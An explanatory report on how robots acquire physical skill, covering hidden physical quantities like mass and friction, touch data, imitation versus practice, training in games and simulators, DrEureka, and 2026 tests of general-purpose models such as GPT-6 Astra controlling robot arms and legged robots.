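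No one knows whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Goldberg expects it to need more, because choosing the motions of many joints is harder than choosing the next word. But GEN-1 reached success rates of 99% on several simple tasks after pre-training on half a million hours of data, less than 0.05% of Goldberg's reading total. Xiaomi's success rate in unfamiliar settings rose from about 25% to 75% as the company added data, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*. More data clearly narrows this part of the gap, and robots can be useful before it closes. Language models can also speed up data preparation. Xiaomi had an AI model label its 100,000 hours of data in about two weeks.

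### What a video of sliding leaves out

More recordings don't help if they all leave out the quantity that matters. Suppose a video shows a bar lying flat on a table. Someone pushes it and lets go, and it slides to a stop. When the hand releases it at speed v, the bar has kinetic energy ½mv², where m is its mass. Friction removes energy μmgd over a distance d, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The bar stops when the two are equal. The mass appears on both sides and cancels:

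d = v²/(2μg)

If a bar sliding on a level surface starts at 1 metre per second and stops after 17 cm, the coefficient of friction, μ, is about 0.3. We can work that out from a video, but we can't work out the bar's mass, because a 200-gram bar and a 2-kilogram bar would slide the same distance.

Now suppose the bar is standing upright and a robot has to push against it without knocking it over. The bar's weight is evenly distributed, its base is w = 6 cm wide, and the robot pushes horizontally at a height of h = 20 cm. The bar starts to tip when the turning effect of the push, Fh, exceeds that of the weight, mgw/2. The limit is therefore:

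F = mgw/(2h)

This comes to about 0.3 newtons for the light bar and 2.9 for the heavy one, so a push of 1 newton topples the light bar and leaves the heavy one standing. The light bar tips before it slides, because sliding would take about 0.6 newtons.

Reasoning alone cannot determine the mass from this video, because both masses would produce the same images. A model could guess from the material, as models in the QuantiPhy tests guessed sizes and speeds, but it would guess wrong if the bar were a hollow tube painted to look like solid steel. A different video might help, such as one where the bar hits an object of known mass. The robot could also lay the bar flat and drag it at a steady speed while measuring the force. Since F = μmg and μ is known, a reading of 5.9 newtons means the mass is 2 kilograms. Better reasoning therefore helps the robot choose what to measure, provided it can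 touch the bar and sense force.

Many hidden quantities change during a physical task, so one measurement isn't enough. Goldberg's editorial explains that friction varies with microscopic differences in the surfaces, and that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. O'Shei notes that even video with hand tracking doesn't record the forces at the joints or the feedback from touch. The RH20T dataset, which Davison describes, includes measurements of force, sound and touch from more than 110,000 robot sequences of tasks such as plugging in cables and cutting vegetables. A model can learn from these measurements when contact begins and how to adjust as it changes.

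### Trials, resets and wear

A robot can't practise faster than the physical world allows. DeepSeek-R1 could learn from millions of attempts because software can run many attempts in parallel and repeat them at little cost. Simulation can give robots a similar advantage in some tasks. According to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*, Figure obtained "years of simulated demonstrations in a few hours" when it taught a humanoid to walk. However, simulators are much less reliable for gripping and handling objects.

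Testing a robot also takes time. Generalist shows GEN-1 folding more than 200 boxes in a row. If a robot succeeds n times without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, and it assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody picked out the best stretch. For 200 boxes, the limit is about 1.5%. Showing that the robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 successes in a row. That is ten hours at GEN-1's speed of 12 seconds per box, while a software company could run 3,000 tests of a program at the same time.

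Mistakes can also cause expensive damage or injury, so trial and error is more practical for some physical tasks than for others. In the A3 interview, Goldberg points out that a dropped package hardly matters in a warehouse, while a dropped silicon wafer may cost tens of thousands of dollars and a dropped tray of hot soup can injure someone.

A system already trained on other data needs fewer trials to learn a new task. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the next model, after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar. After brief training on five minutes of data per task, it succeeded 83% of the time. But reaching a success rate that a factory would accept still takes practice, and confirming that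 rate takes many more attempts.

After each trial, someone or something has to reset the scene to its starting state. In a digital environment, a program can do this by restoring a saved copy. In one of Goldberg's projects, a robot builds shapes such as a giraffe out of blocks, then the table tilts, the blocks fall back into a bin and the robot builds again, ten times in all. This works because the blocks survive the fall. A broken cup can't be restored, so each one broken during practice has to be replaced.

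Robots often lack a ready-made way to check whether they have completed a task. Around 2016, Google had a group of robot arms practise on their own, and a system scored each attempt by whether the arm had grasped an object, according to Construction Physics. A grasp is easy to check, but it is harder to judge whether a sandwich has enough peanut butter, and a camera may not reveal that a screw is loose. A multimodal model can judge many results from images, so better reasoning should help, but some checks require another sensor or a second physical test.

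Practice also wears out the machine. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied arms for Generalist's work, advertises an average of 100,000 hours between failures. That is more than 11 years of continuous use for one arm, but in a fleet of 1,000 it means a failure about every four days. This is the maker's own figure and doesn't cover the hand, where jointed fingers are much more fragile. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, writes that nobody has made jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lived enough for real industrial use. Worn fingertips may also grip differently, so a policy that worked last month may need adjusting. Maintenance and sturdier parts reduce this problem, but a better language model does very little about it.

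### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built robots including the Roomba vacuum cleaner and warehouse machines, published that essay in September 2025. He was responding to companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to teach their humanoid robots dexterity by showing them videos of people at work.

Brooks argues that when machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, engineers already knew how to prepare the signal. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record touch, send it over a distance and replay it. Human hands depend heavily on touch. They have about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Video captures none of these signals, so Brooks concludes that companies are collecting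 the wrong data. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades.

As evidence, he describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. She does light the match in the end, but she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and she had learned the skill with normal fingertips. The videos show that touch makes handling small objects much faster, but not that a robot needs human-like touch to do useful work or that it can't learn from people who have it.

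Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported results on some of the tasks that Brooks had cited as beyond today's robots. The tasks come from a list of "Robot Olympics" challenges by the roboticist Benjie Holson. The company completed the hardest task in three of the five categories and an easier one in the other two, though its robots succeeded only about half the time. More data would not have fixed the problems with two of the remaining tasks. One was impossible because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the other was peeling an orange, which the robot could do only with a tool that the rules didn't allow.

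DYNA-2 is a more direct test, because Dyna pre-trained it on video of people and no robot data. The company reports that success on high-precision manufacturing tasks rose from 20% to between 80% and 90% as it increased the amount of video and kept the later robot-specific training the same. After training on 13 minutes of data from a pair of five-fingered robot hands, the model could also twist open a bottle cap. Dyna chose the tasks and reported the results itself, but they are still strong evidence that video without touch can teach precise manipulation.

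Video may work better than Brooks expected because the people in it can feel what they are doing. When a cup starts to slip, a person tightens their grip, and the video shows the fingers moving even though it doesn't show the pressure. A person operating a robot from a distance often can't feel what the robot touches, and Generalist says this makes their movements slower and less fluid than those of people wearing its devices. A model trained on natural human movement can therefore learn some of the effects of touch from data that doesn't record touch, though it learns less when a grip tightens without visible movement.

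Brooks's broader claim about human-level dexterity still stands, because the tasks robots have managed so far are much simpler than the range of things a hand can do. His prediction that video is a dead end has held up less well. Progress on touch depends on sensing hardware and the data recorded with it, and companies and laboratories are starting to collect the data he wants. According to IBM, the robotics startup Genesis AI has workers wear gloves with sensors and builds robot hands shaped like human ones, so that movements transfer more directly. Brooks praises a device from MIT in which a person's fingers control a robot hand equipped with touch sensors.

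### Skill that instructions don't convey

People also struggle to learn physical skills from words. Physical Intelligence compares programming a robot to telling someone how to play the violin. Even with an expert's instructions, the student still has to practise. Such skills, which people have but can't fully explain, are called tacit.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help with such skills. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five biology tasks, with no training beyond safety and a four-hour introduction to the models. The assessors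 didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which fits the idea that people learn hand skills better by watching than by reading.

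Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also measured what AI added to internet access, which already provided written instructions and videos. The trial doesn't isolate tacit skill either, because some of the failures came from bad information. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers to questions that had nothing to do with hand movements.

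Newer models make fewer factual errors, which could remove some of those failures even if hand skills remain hard to explain. People have also had more practice using AI, and a model that can follow live video could correct a movement as it happens. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It is even weaker evidence about robots, because a novice starts with a working hand and a sense of touch, while a robot can repeat a successful movement exactly and copy what it has learned to every robot of the same design.

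## What practice in digital environments and simulators adds

The novices in the biology trial could read about every step, but they had to try it to find out whether their own version worked. Digital environments give an AI system a much lower-cost way to act, see what happens and try something else if the result is wrong. How much this helps a robot depends on how much physics the environment contains and how closely the system's controls resemble a robot's.

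### How acting differs from reading

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a game with two boxes to explain what a system can miss if it only watches. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Suppose a model learns from records of this expert. In the records, opening box 1 always goes with finding a prize:

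P(prize | expert opens box 1) = 1

The model then has to play without knowing where the prize is. Since the expert opened each box half the time, the model picks one at random, and its real chance of success is:

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The "do" marks an action the model takes itself, so the choice carries no information about where the prize is. In the records, the choice did correlate with the prize's location, because the expert knew where the prize was. A model that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it will be certain of a prize whichever box it opens. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

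The result of the action can correct the mistake. A frog in box 1 means the prize is in box 2, so a second attempt would succeed. But the model can infer this only if it treats the first choice as its own, because the expert's records never show anyone finding a frog.

The problem disappears if the model has all the information the expert had, for example if the boxes are glass. Many physical tasks are more like the closed boxes. A person who has just filled an opaque cup grips it more firmly, but a robot that copies the grip from a video may have no way to detect that the cup is full.

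### Whether imitators can learn to correct themselves

A common objection to language models is that they learn from other people's behaviour and so cannot learn to correct their own. This worry is reasonable because experts make few mistakes, so their records contain few examples of recovery. A small error may put an imitator in a situation the expert never faced, where it is likely to make another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, add that an imitator never observes the results of the actions the expert rejected.

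*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether imitation could teach a system to experiment. The task had five variables, whose effects on one another changed from episode to episode. An expert set each variable in turn, watched the others, and then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The learning agent trained only by copying the expert's recorded actions. In every training example, variable D had no effect on variable E, but in the hardest test, changing D was the best way to increase E. The agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward.

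Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next token. After four worked examples in its prompt, it could apply a strategy for experimenting to a feature that had not mattered in any of them, provided the examples included explanations or reasoning. Imitation can therefore teach a system how to learn from its own actions, but only if the training data shows people experimenting and the system can act when it faces the new problem. The tests used small, tidy problems, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active practice to produce more robust strategies.

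Other experiments support that expectation. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), after a model practised revising its own answers to mathematics problems, it fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers on a second attempt, up from 9.5%, and made 1.4% of its right ones wrong, down from 15.8%. In programming, fine-tuning on fixed pairs of wrong and corrected answers worked nearly as well as this practice for repairing programs the model was given, but it made the model worse at correcting its own.

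Zhang and colleagues let models try alternatives to the expert's action at each step and recorded the outcomes without scoring them. In one version, the model learned to predict each action's outcome, and in another it learned to explain why the expert's action was better. Both versions beat imitation in all eight environments, which included web browsing, tool use and text-based household tasks. In a simulated online shop, the smallest model's success rate rose from 41.8% to as much as 60.2%.

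A comparison in that study shows that the outcomes mattered. When an 8-billion-parameter model learned from explanations of the expert's actions without seeing the outcomes of the alternatives, its success rate in the shop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. When the training included those outcomes, the rate rose to about 58%. The objection is therefore wrong about what imitation can teach, but right that systems learn self-correction better from their own mistakes. It also applies less to current language models, which practise extensively through reinforcement learning.

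### Environments with more and less physics

Practice can only teach a system about things that affect the outcome. The table orders digital environments roughly by how much physics they contain.

| Environment | Physics | What practice can teach | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal and code | None | Testing ideas, finding errors, persisting through long tasks | Space, motion and contact |
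| Text game | Rules in words, such as opening a drawer before looking inside | The order of steps, where to search | Shape, size and appearance |
| Video game | Simplified space, movement and collisions | Navigation, timing, reacting to images | Realistic forces, a robot's joints |
| Learned world model | Patterns in the recordings it was trained on | Acting in varied, realistic-looking scenes | Reliable forces and measurements |
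| Physics simulator | Explicit masses, friction and contact forces | Balance, walking, some handling of objects | Any effect that nobody has modelled |

The categories overlap. Some video games use a physics engine, and a learned world model may produce a more realistic-looking scene than a simulator does, even though it doesn't calculate forces. The top row is also more useful for robotics than it may seem, because an agent that has learned to revise its code after an error can do the same when the code moves a robot arm. It won't learn from a terminal how physical objects behave, though, such as that a wet cup is slippery.

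### ALFWorld: from text to a visual simulator

An early experiment, *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), measured what happens when an agent moves from a text environment to a visual one. It used two versions of the same simulated homes. In the text version, the agent reads sentences such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1" and types commands such as "put mug 1 on desk 2". In the visual version, it receives images and has to move through the rooms. In each task, the agent has to find an object, sometimes wash, heat or cool it, and put it in the right place.

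The agent practised only in text. A rule-based expert supplied the correct command for each situation the agent reached, including situations that followed the agent's own mistakes. For the visual version, Shridhar and colleagues added an object detector that turned images into sentences and a controller that turned the agent's commands into movements. The table gives success rates across all task types.

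| Test | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text version | 40% | 35% |
| Visual version, with perfect vision and movement | 37% | 26% |
| Visual version, with the actual detector and controller | 19% | 10% |
| Same, but the agent learned only from recorded demonstrations | 6% | 5% |

In new rooms, the agent lost 9 percentage points because the two worlds followed different rules. For example, the text game lets a player put a large pot into a small microwave. The agent lost another 16 points to errors in vision and movement. An agent that had learned from recordings of the expert did much worse, which again suggests that agents learn something from practice that they don't learn from recordings.

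Practice in text sometimes worked better than practice in the more physical visual simulator. In a separate comparison that gave agents perfect vision and movement, those trained in text completed 34.3% of tasks in new rooms, against 23.1% for those trained in the simulator. Text training was also about seven times faster. In familiar rooms, agents trained in the simulator did better, completing 33.6% of tasks against 27.1%. Shridhar and colleagues' explanation is that text let the agent concentrate on the task, while agents trained on images learned too much about particular rooms.

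Success rates in the text version of ALFWorld have since risen a great deal. Zhang and colleagues' models reached 78% to 81% through imitation, and 82% to 86% after also learning from their own actions. But these scores don't show better physical skills. Even the visual version treats picking up a mug as a single command, so an agent can master ALFWorld without learning to grip anything.

### Agents trained in video games

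Video games add continuous movement and time pressure. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a small Gemini model on recordings of people playing 3D games, then had it practise tasks that a program could check. The agent takes screen images as input and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. It roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to that of experienced players. Without the game training, the same Gemini model completed 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and a larger one completed 7.0%. In 2025, general training on text and images did not produce a competent player of these games, even with considerable work on the prompts.

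Some of the skill carried over to unfamiliar games. In Minecraft, which was not part of its game training, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor completed tasks in two. The tasks were not easy, since people who had never played Minecraft succeeded on about 19% of a sample of them at their first attempt. These people improved after two or three tasks, which makes a fair comparison with SIMA 2 difficult.

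The SIMA Team then let the agent teach itself ASKA, another game it had not trained on. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. The agent trained on the scored attempts and repeated the cycle. It passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks at first and eventually passed all of them, with an average score above that of experienced players. Because of the risk of reward hacking, these scores alone are weak evidence. But in another test, when people directed an agent trained this way through the game, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

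SIMA 2 also practised inside Genie 3, a learned world model that generates an interactive scene from a description. After training in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, it scored higher on most tasks in natural landscapes it had not practised in. This is early evidence that an agent can train in a learned world model and that the benefits can carry over to different scenes. However, the tasks mainly tested navigation, and a Gemini model again did the scoring. The SIMA Team presents robotics as a future application but did not test the agent on a robot.

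Transfer between games has limits. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. In unfamiliar games, its success rate was up to 52% higher in relative terms than that of a model trained from scratch, equivalent to a rise from 25% to 38%. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) summarises a study that compared 120 combinations of data volume, model size and variety of game worlds. More variety helped in related worlds but did little in very different ones. Early in training, models seemed to learn how to use the interface, which helped in all worlds. Later gains were confined to the training worlds and similar ones.

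That pattern is a concern for robotics, because both the interface and the world change when a model moves from digital environments to a robot. *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (2026) points out that keyboard and mouse events don't correspond directly to robot controls. Its method therefore uses game recordings to train a model to predict events and future images, and leaves the part that controls the robot unchanged.

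Choi, Jung and colleagues' *D2E* (2025) trained a model with about a billion parameters on more than 1,300 hours of gameplay, then adapted it to robot tasks. The model scored 96.6% on LIBERO, a set of object-handling tasks, and 83.3% on a navigation test, matching or beating models up to seven times its size. But the additional gameplay that software had labelled automatically did not improve results on the handling tasks, and both tests ran in simulation.

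*From Gameplay to Policy* (2026) reports results on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a gripper. People played games with their bare hands, and a model learned from the recordings to predict where to touch an object and what the scene should look like partway through a task. A robot policy trained on few demonstrations succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts without these predictions and 41 of 60 with them. A version with the same extra component but no game training succeeded 28 times, so the improvement came from the games. With so few attempts, the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 36 percentage points. Bare-hand play is also much closer to a robot's task than pressing keys is, so this result is better evidence for recording hands than for training on ordinary video games.

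### How robots learn in simulation

A physics simulator can let a system practise with a robot's own controls. Engineers first build the scene, which for the cup task means describing the arm, its motors and sensors, the cup and the shelf. They also write a reward function, a program that scores each attempt. Next they choose which physical properties to vary and set a range for each, such as friction between 0.3 and 0.7. The simulator draws new values from these ranges for each practice run. This technique is called domain randomisation. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π to increase its average reward over N runs:

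J(π) = (1/N) × [R(π, ξ₁) + R(π, ξ₂) + … + R(π, ξ_N)]

Here ξᵢ stands for the physical properties in run i, and R(π, ξᵢ) is the reward policy π earns with those properties. Finally, the engineers put the policy on the real robot, in the simplest case without further training.

Without the variation, a small error in the simulator can ruin the result. Suppose a robot has to slide a cup along a shelf so that it stops within 1 cm of a mark. The formula for the sliding bar, d = v²/(2μg), applies here too. In a simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a cup released at 1 metre per second slides 10.2 cm, so the policy learns to release it 10.2 cm before the mark. If friction on the real shelf is 0.4, the cup slides 12.7 cm and stops 2.5 cm past the mark, so the policy fails every time despite always succeeding in simulation. This loss of performance between simulation and reality is called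 the sim-to-real gap.

Now suppose half the practice runs use a friction of 0.4 and half use 0.5, and an attempt earns 1 for stopping within a centimetre of the mark and 0 otherwise. No single speed from that release point works for both frictions. The best compromise, 94 cm per second, misses by 1.1 cm in both cases, so a policy that always releases the cup there at the same speed can earn at most 0.5 on average. If the robot instead pushes the cup almost to the mark and lets go at 10 cm per second, the cup slides only about another millimetre at either friction and the average reward is 1, so training will favour the gentle push.

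Domain randomisation leaves the real friction unknown, so it favours policies that work without that value or can react to what happens. This often makes them slower, and the method only helps if the ranges are well chosen. Narrow ranges may exclude the real shelf, but if they are too wide, the policy is trained for conditions it will never meet and may learn to use too much force or fail to learn the task at all.

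### DrEureka: a language model sets up the training

Choosing rewards and ranges used to require a lot of expert trial and error. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave the job to GPT-4. They supplied the task description and information about the simulator as text, and GPT-4 wrote several reward functions as code. Their software trained a policy with each one and returned the results to GPT-4, which wrote improved versions. The researchers also asked for safe, smooth behaviour, because a policy can raise its score in simulation by straining motors in ways a real robot couldn't tolerate.

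GPT-4 then had to decide which physical properties to vary and by how much. To give it realistic limits, the software changed one property at a time and recorded the values at which the first policy still worked. Within those limits, GPT-4 chose low values for bounciness, for example, on the grounds that the task didn't involve bouncing. It produced 16 sets of ranges, and the researchers trained policies with each set and tested them on a four-legged robot that was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second.

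| Training set-up | Speed of the real robot (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| Rewards and ranges designed by people | 1.32 |
| DrEureka, average of all 16 sets | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best set | 1.83 |
| DrEureka's rewards, no variation | 1.21 |
| DrEureka's rewards, widest ranges that passed the tests | 1.43 |
| DrEureka's rewards, random choice within those ranges | 0.98 |
| DrEureka's rewards, GPT-4's choice without the test results | 0.09 |
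| Earlier version, with no safety instruction or variation | 0 |

The average is a fairer measure than the best result, because Ma and colleagues had to test all 16 sets on the robot to find the best one. The comparison with the human-designed policy is also inexact, because that policy was trained for a range of speeds.

In the lower rows, when GPT-4 did not have the results of the simulator tests, 15 of the 16 policies moved so dangerously that the researchers counted them as zero. Random choices within the tested limits also did much worse than GPT-4's choices within them. GPT-4's knowledge of physics was therefore useful, but it needed numbers from the simulator. Knowledge from general training clearly helped a robot acquire a physical skill here, even though GPT-4 never controlled the robot.

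DrEureka also trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no ready-made set-up. Although the simulator could not accurately represent a soft, bouncy ball, the robot stayed on a real one in the laboratory for an average of 15.4 seconds, wearing a loose safety strap. Its average under the harsher variations in simulation was 10.7 seconds. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on for more than four minutes. A simulator can evidently leave out an important effect and still produce a useful policy, as long as the policy can correct its balance as it goes.

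DrEureka started from an existing simulator. Some coding agents can now build one for a particular task from a short video.

### Physics engines and learned world models

A simulator takes a state sₜ and an action aₜ and produces the next state sₜ₊₁. A physics engine calculates that state from equations and explicit quantities such as mass, position and friction, while a learned world model predicts it from patterns in its training data, often as a new image. The practical difference is what developers can control and check.

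With a physics engine, they can set friction to exactly 0.4, repeat the run and read off the force on the cup. They can also vary one property while keeping the rest fixed, as DrEureka did. But a person or program has to specify the scene, and the engine only includes effects that its developers have put into equations. Soft, wet and crumbling materials are especially difficult to simulate.

A learned world model can generate a cluttered kitchen from a one-sentence description and may reproduce effects that are hard to write down, such as the way a towel folds. This makes it attractive for practising perception and navigation. But a model that predicts only images has no separate setting for friction, and it may show a cup coming to rest convincingly but in the wrong place. Each prediction also becomes the starting point for the next, so small errors can build up over a long task.

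The two approaches can be combined. *A Survey of Physical AI* (2026) argues that VLAs usually cannot predict how the world will respond to their actions, and that world models could fill this gap with knowledge of friction, contact and timing that language conveys poorly. In *I changed my mind about world models*, Lorica (2026) is more doubtful about their value for narrow industrial tasks. Recent robots have performed some of these tasks with a general-purpose language model, ordinary robotics software and a physics engine, so Lorica wants developers of learned world models to show what theirs add. That demand is reasonable where an engine already handles the physics well, but less persuasive for cloth, food or homes that nobody has modelled.

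### When simulation fails

A simulator only has to be accurate enough that policies which do well in it also do well on the robot. Lorica notes that small errors in friction, weight, stiffness or contact can make a policy that works in simulation fail on the robot. These errors matter most when the task has a narrow tolerance and the robot can't correct itself in time. The sliding cup task meets both conditions, since it has a narrow tolerance and nothing can change the cup's path after release. A walking robot can often recover from a similar error with its next step.

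Training can also worsen the effects of a simulator's errors, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour earns the most reward, including behaviour that works only in simulation. The earlier version of DrEureka, for example, produced policies that walked in the simulator but not at all on the real robot. A faster computer would not have solved this, because more practice in the same flawed simulator only teaches a policy to exploit the flaw more thoroughly. The remedies are better rewards, wider variation in the simulation and trials on the real machine.

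Real trials are also essential when a quantity is hidden, like the mass of the upright bar in the earlier example. Lorica describes an actual robot that knocked over a metal bar after preparing in simulation. Practising with a wide range of masses might have produced a gentler push, but only a real trial could show whether it was gentle enough.

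## How well general-purpose models control robots

In 2026, several groups used general-purpose models to choose robots' movements in real trials. Some models failed at almost everything, while others outscored systems trained on robot data. Part of the difference comes from the models themselves, but much of it comes from how researchers connected them to the robots.

### Five ways to connect a model to a robot

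A model that sets the force in every joint needs far more physical skill than one that sends a "walk forward" command to a trained policy. The table lists the main ways a model can control a robot.

| Connection | What the model produces | What other software does | Does the model's speed matter during the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forces | A force for each joint | Passes it to the motors | Yes, critically if the robot can fall |
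| Writing a controller | A program that turns sensor readings into commands | Runs the program | No |
| Training a policy | A reward function, a network design and a training plan | Trains the network, which then runs the robot | No |
| Supervising a trained policy | Instructions, or corrections to proposed movements | A trained network works out the movements | Somewhat |
| Movement commands | A target position for the gripper | Calculates joint angles and drives the motors | Yes, but an arm can usually wait |

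Writing a controller is a form of code-as-policy. Setting joint forces, giving movement commands and supervising a policy are forms of live control, though a model that supervises a policy also relies on that policy's robot training.

Berman and colleagues tested all five connections in a study published for Anthropic in July 2026, and the ranking of the models changed from one connection to the next. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote programs that balanced a four-legged robot about as well as programs from the best Claude models, but they fell far behind when they had to drive the motors themselves. In the pinball-like task, GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy, although it did relatively poorly with other connections.

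A robot program's success also depends on the functions it can call. The Decoder reports that models writing these programs failed without building blocks designed by people, but that a better harness made up for their absence. With that harness, the models handled changes in object positions about as well as π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, and handled reworded instructions better.

### Anthropic's tests

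Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five companies, mostly in simulation. They began with simple machines, such as a pendulum and a one-legged hopper. Older and newer models did about equally badly on their first attempts at most of these tasks, but the newer ones improved much more when they could try again. Nearly all the models got better results by writing a controller than by training a policy, which also required them to design the reward and manage the training.

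Legged robots were much harder to control. Several models wrote programs that kept a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, balanced for nearly two seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand when it started on its back. No model got the 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position.

The researchers tested object handling with an arm on a fixed base and 40 kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement command, the model received images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but not the objects' coordinates. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 11 of its 200 attempts (5.5%), and some models completed none. Robot-trained models do far better on such tasks, and the small one in *D2E* had a success rate of 96.6%. But newer general-purpose models reached and gripped the right object more often than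 older ones, even when they failed to finish the task. Anthropic found a similar weakness in handling objects in Project Fetch, where its latest models could not move a beach ball precisely with a robot dog.

Success rates rose sharply when the models supervised MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed each movement for the model to accept, change or replace. Yet every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview in particular overrode good proposals too often. The researchers then added three tasks that MolmoAct had never completed, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share of them. The result is rough, with only 36 attempts per model, but it makes sense that a supervisor helps most where the trained policy struggles.

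Balancing needs 83 commands a second, and the models were hundreds of times too slow for that, so the researchers paused the simulator while a model chose joint forces. Those scores show what a model could do if it were fast enough. The simulator kept running in the arm tests because the arm can hold still while it waits for a command. Images usually raised the time per turn to 5 to 15 seconds, and extensive reasoning raised it to 15 to 60 seconds for two of the Claude models. The extra reasoning made little difference to the results in most tests.

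### Sight and spatial memory

To find out what held the models back, Berman and colleagues changed the information they received. One aid was a cursor that the model could move around the gripper camera's image to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the kitchen tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). Depth maps contain similar distance information but barely helped. The models seem to have had trouble turning an image into a measurement, as they did in the QuantiPhy tests, and the cursor did that step for them.

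In another test, the researchers replaced the images with detailed text descriptions written by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the text. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so they were using information from the images that the descriptions left out. The small loss is encouraging for text-only models, although a multimodal model had to view the scene to write the descriptions.

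Keeping track of the robot's position was harder still. The models steered a simulated Go2 using a trained walking policy that kept it balanced. They could guide it to a visible target, but they often failed when they had to remember a layout or find the way back after the markers disappeared. In one task, they had to plan a whole route from a map, without camera images to correct it. They learned to navigate a simple L-shaped hallway after some practice, but on a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a trial, even after 20 practice runs.

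No model completed a loop around an office when controlling a real Go2 robot. Some steered the robot past the opening to a corridor, and others incorrectly judged that it had already turned in. Grok 4.1 Fast responded to its target's reflection in a glass door by making the robot charge at the door until someone stopped it.

Adding a compass reading in degrees as text improved navigation in every configuration the researchers tested. This suggests that a simple sensor can partly make up for this weakness, though it can't supply a memory of the building. When the researchers deleted most of the earlier record during the kitchen tasks, only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, so the models were mainly relying on their last few steps.

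### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Williams, its skill at 3D modelling, which included designing a car transmission, led people to ask whether it could also control robots. The following week, an OpenAI employee showed it using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and by the fifth attempt the picture was very good.

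*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. At each step, Astra received three camera images and the positions of the arms, then chose new targets for the grippers. Ordinary software turned the targets into joint movements, without a trained policy. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, ahead of all 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% with the same controls.

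The table compares Astra's success rates with those of DM0.5, the best of the 40 policies.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

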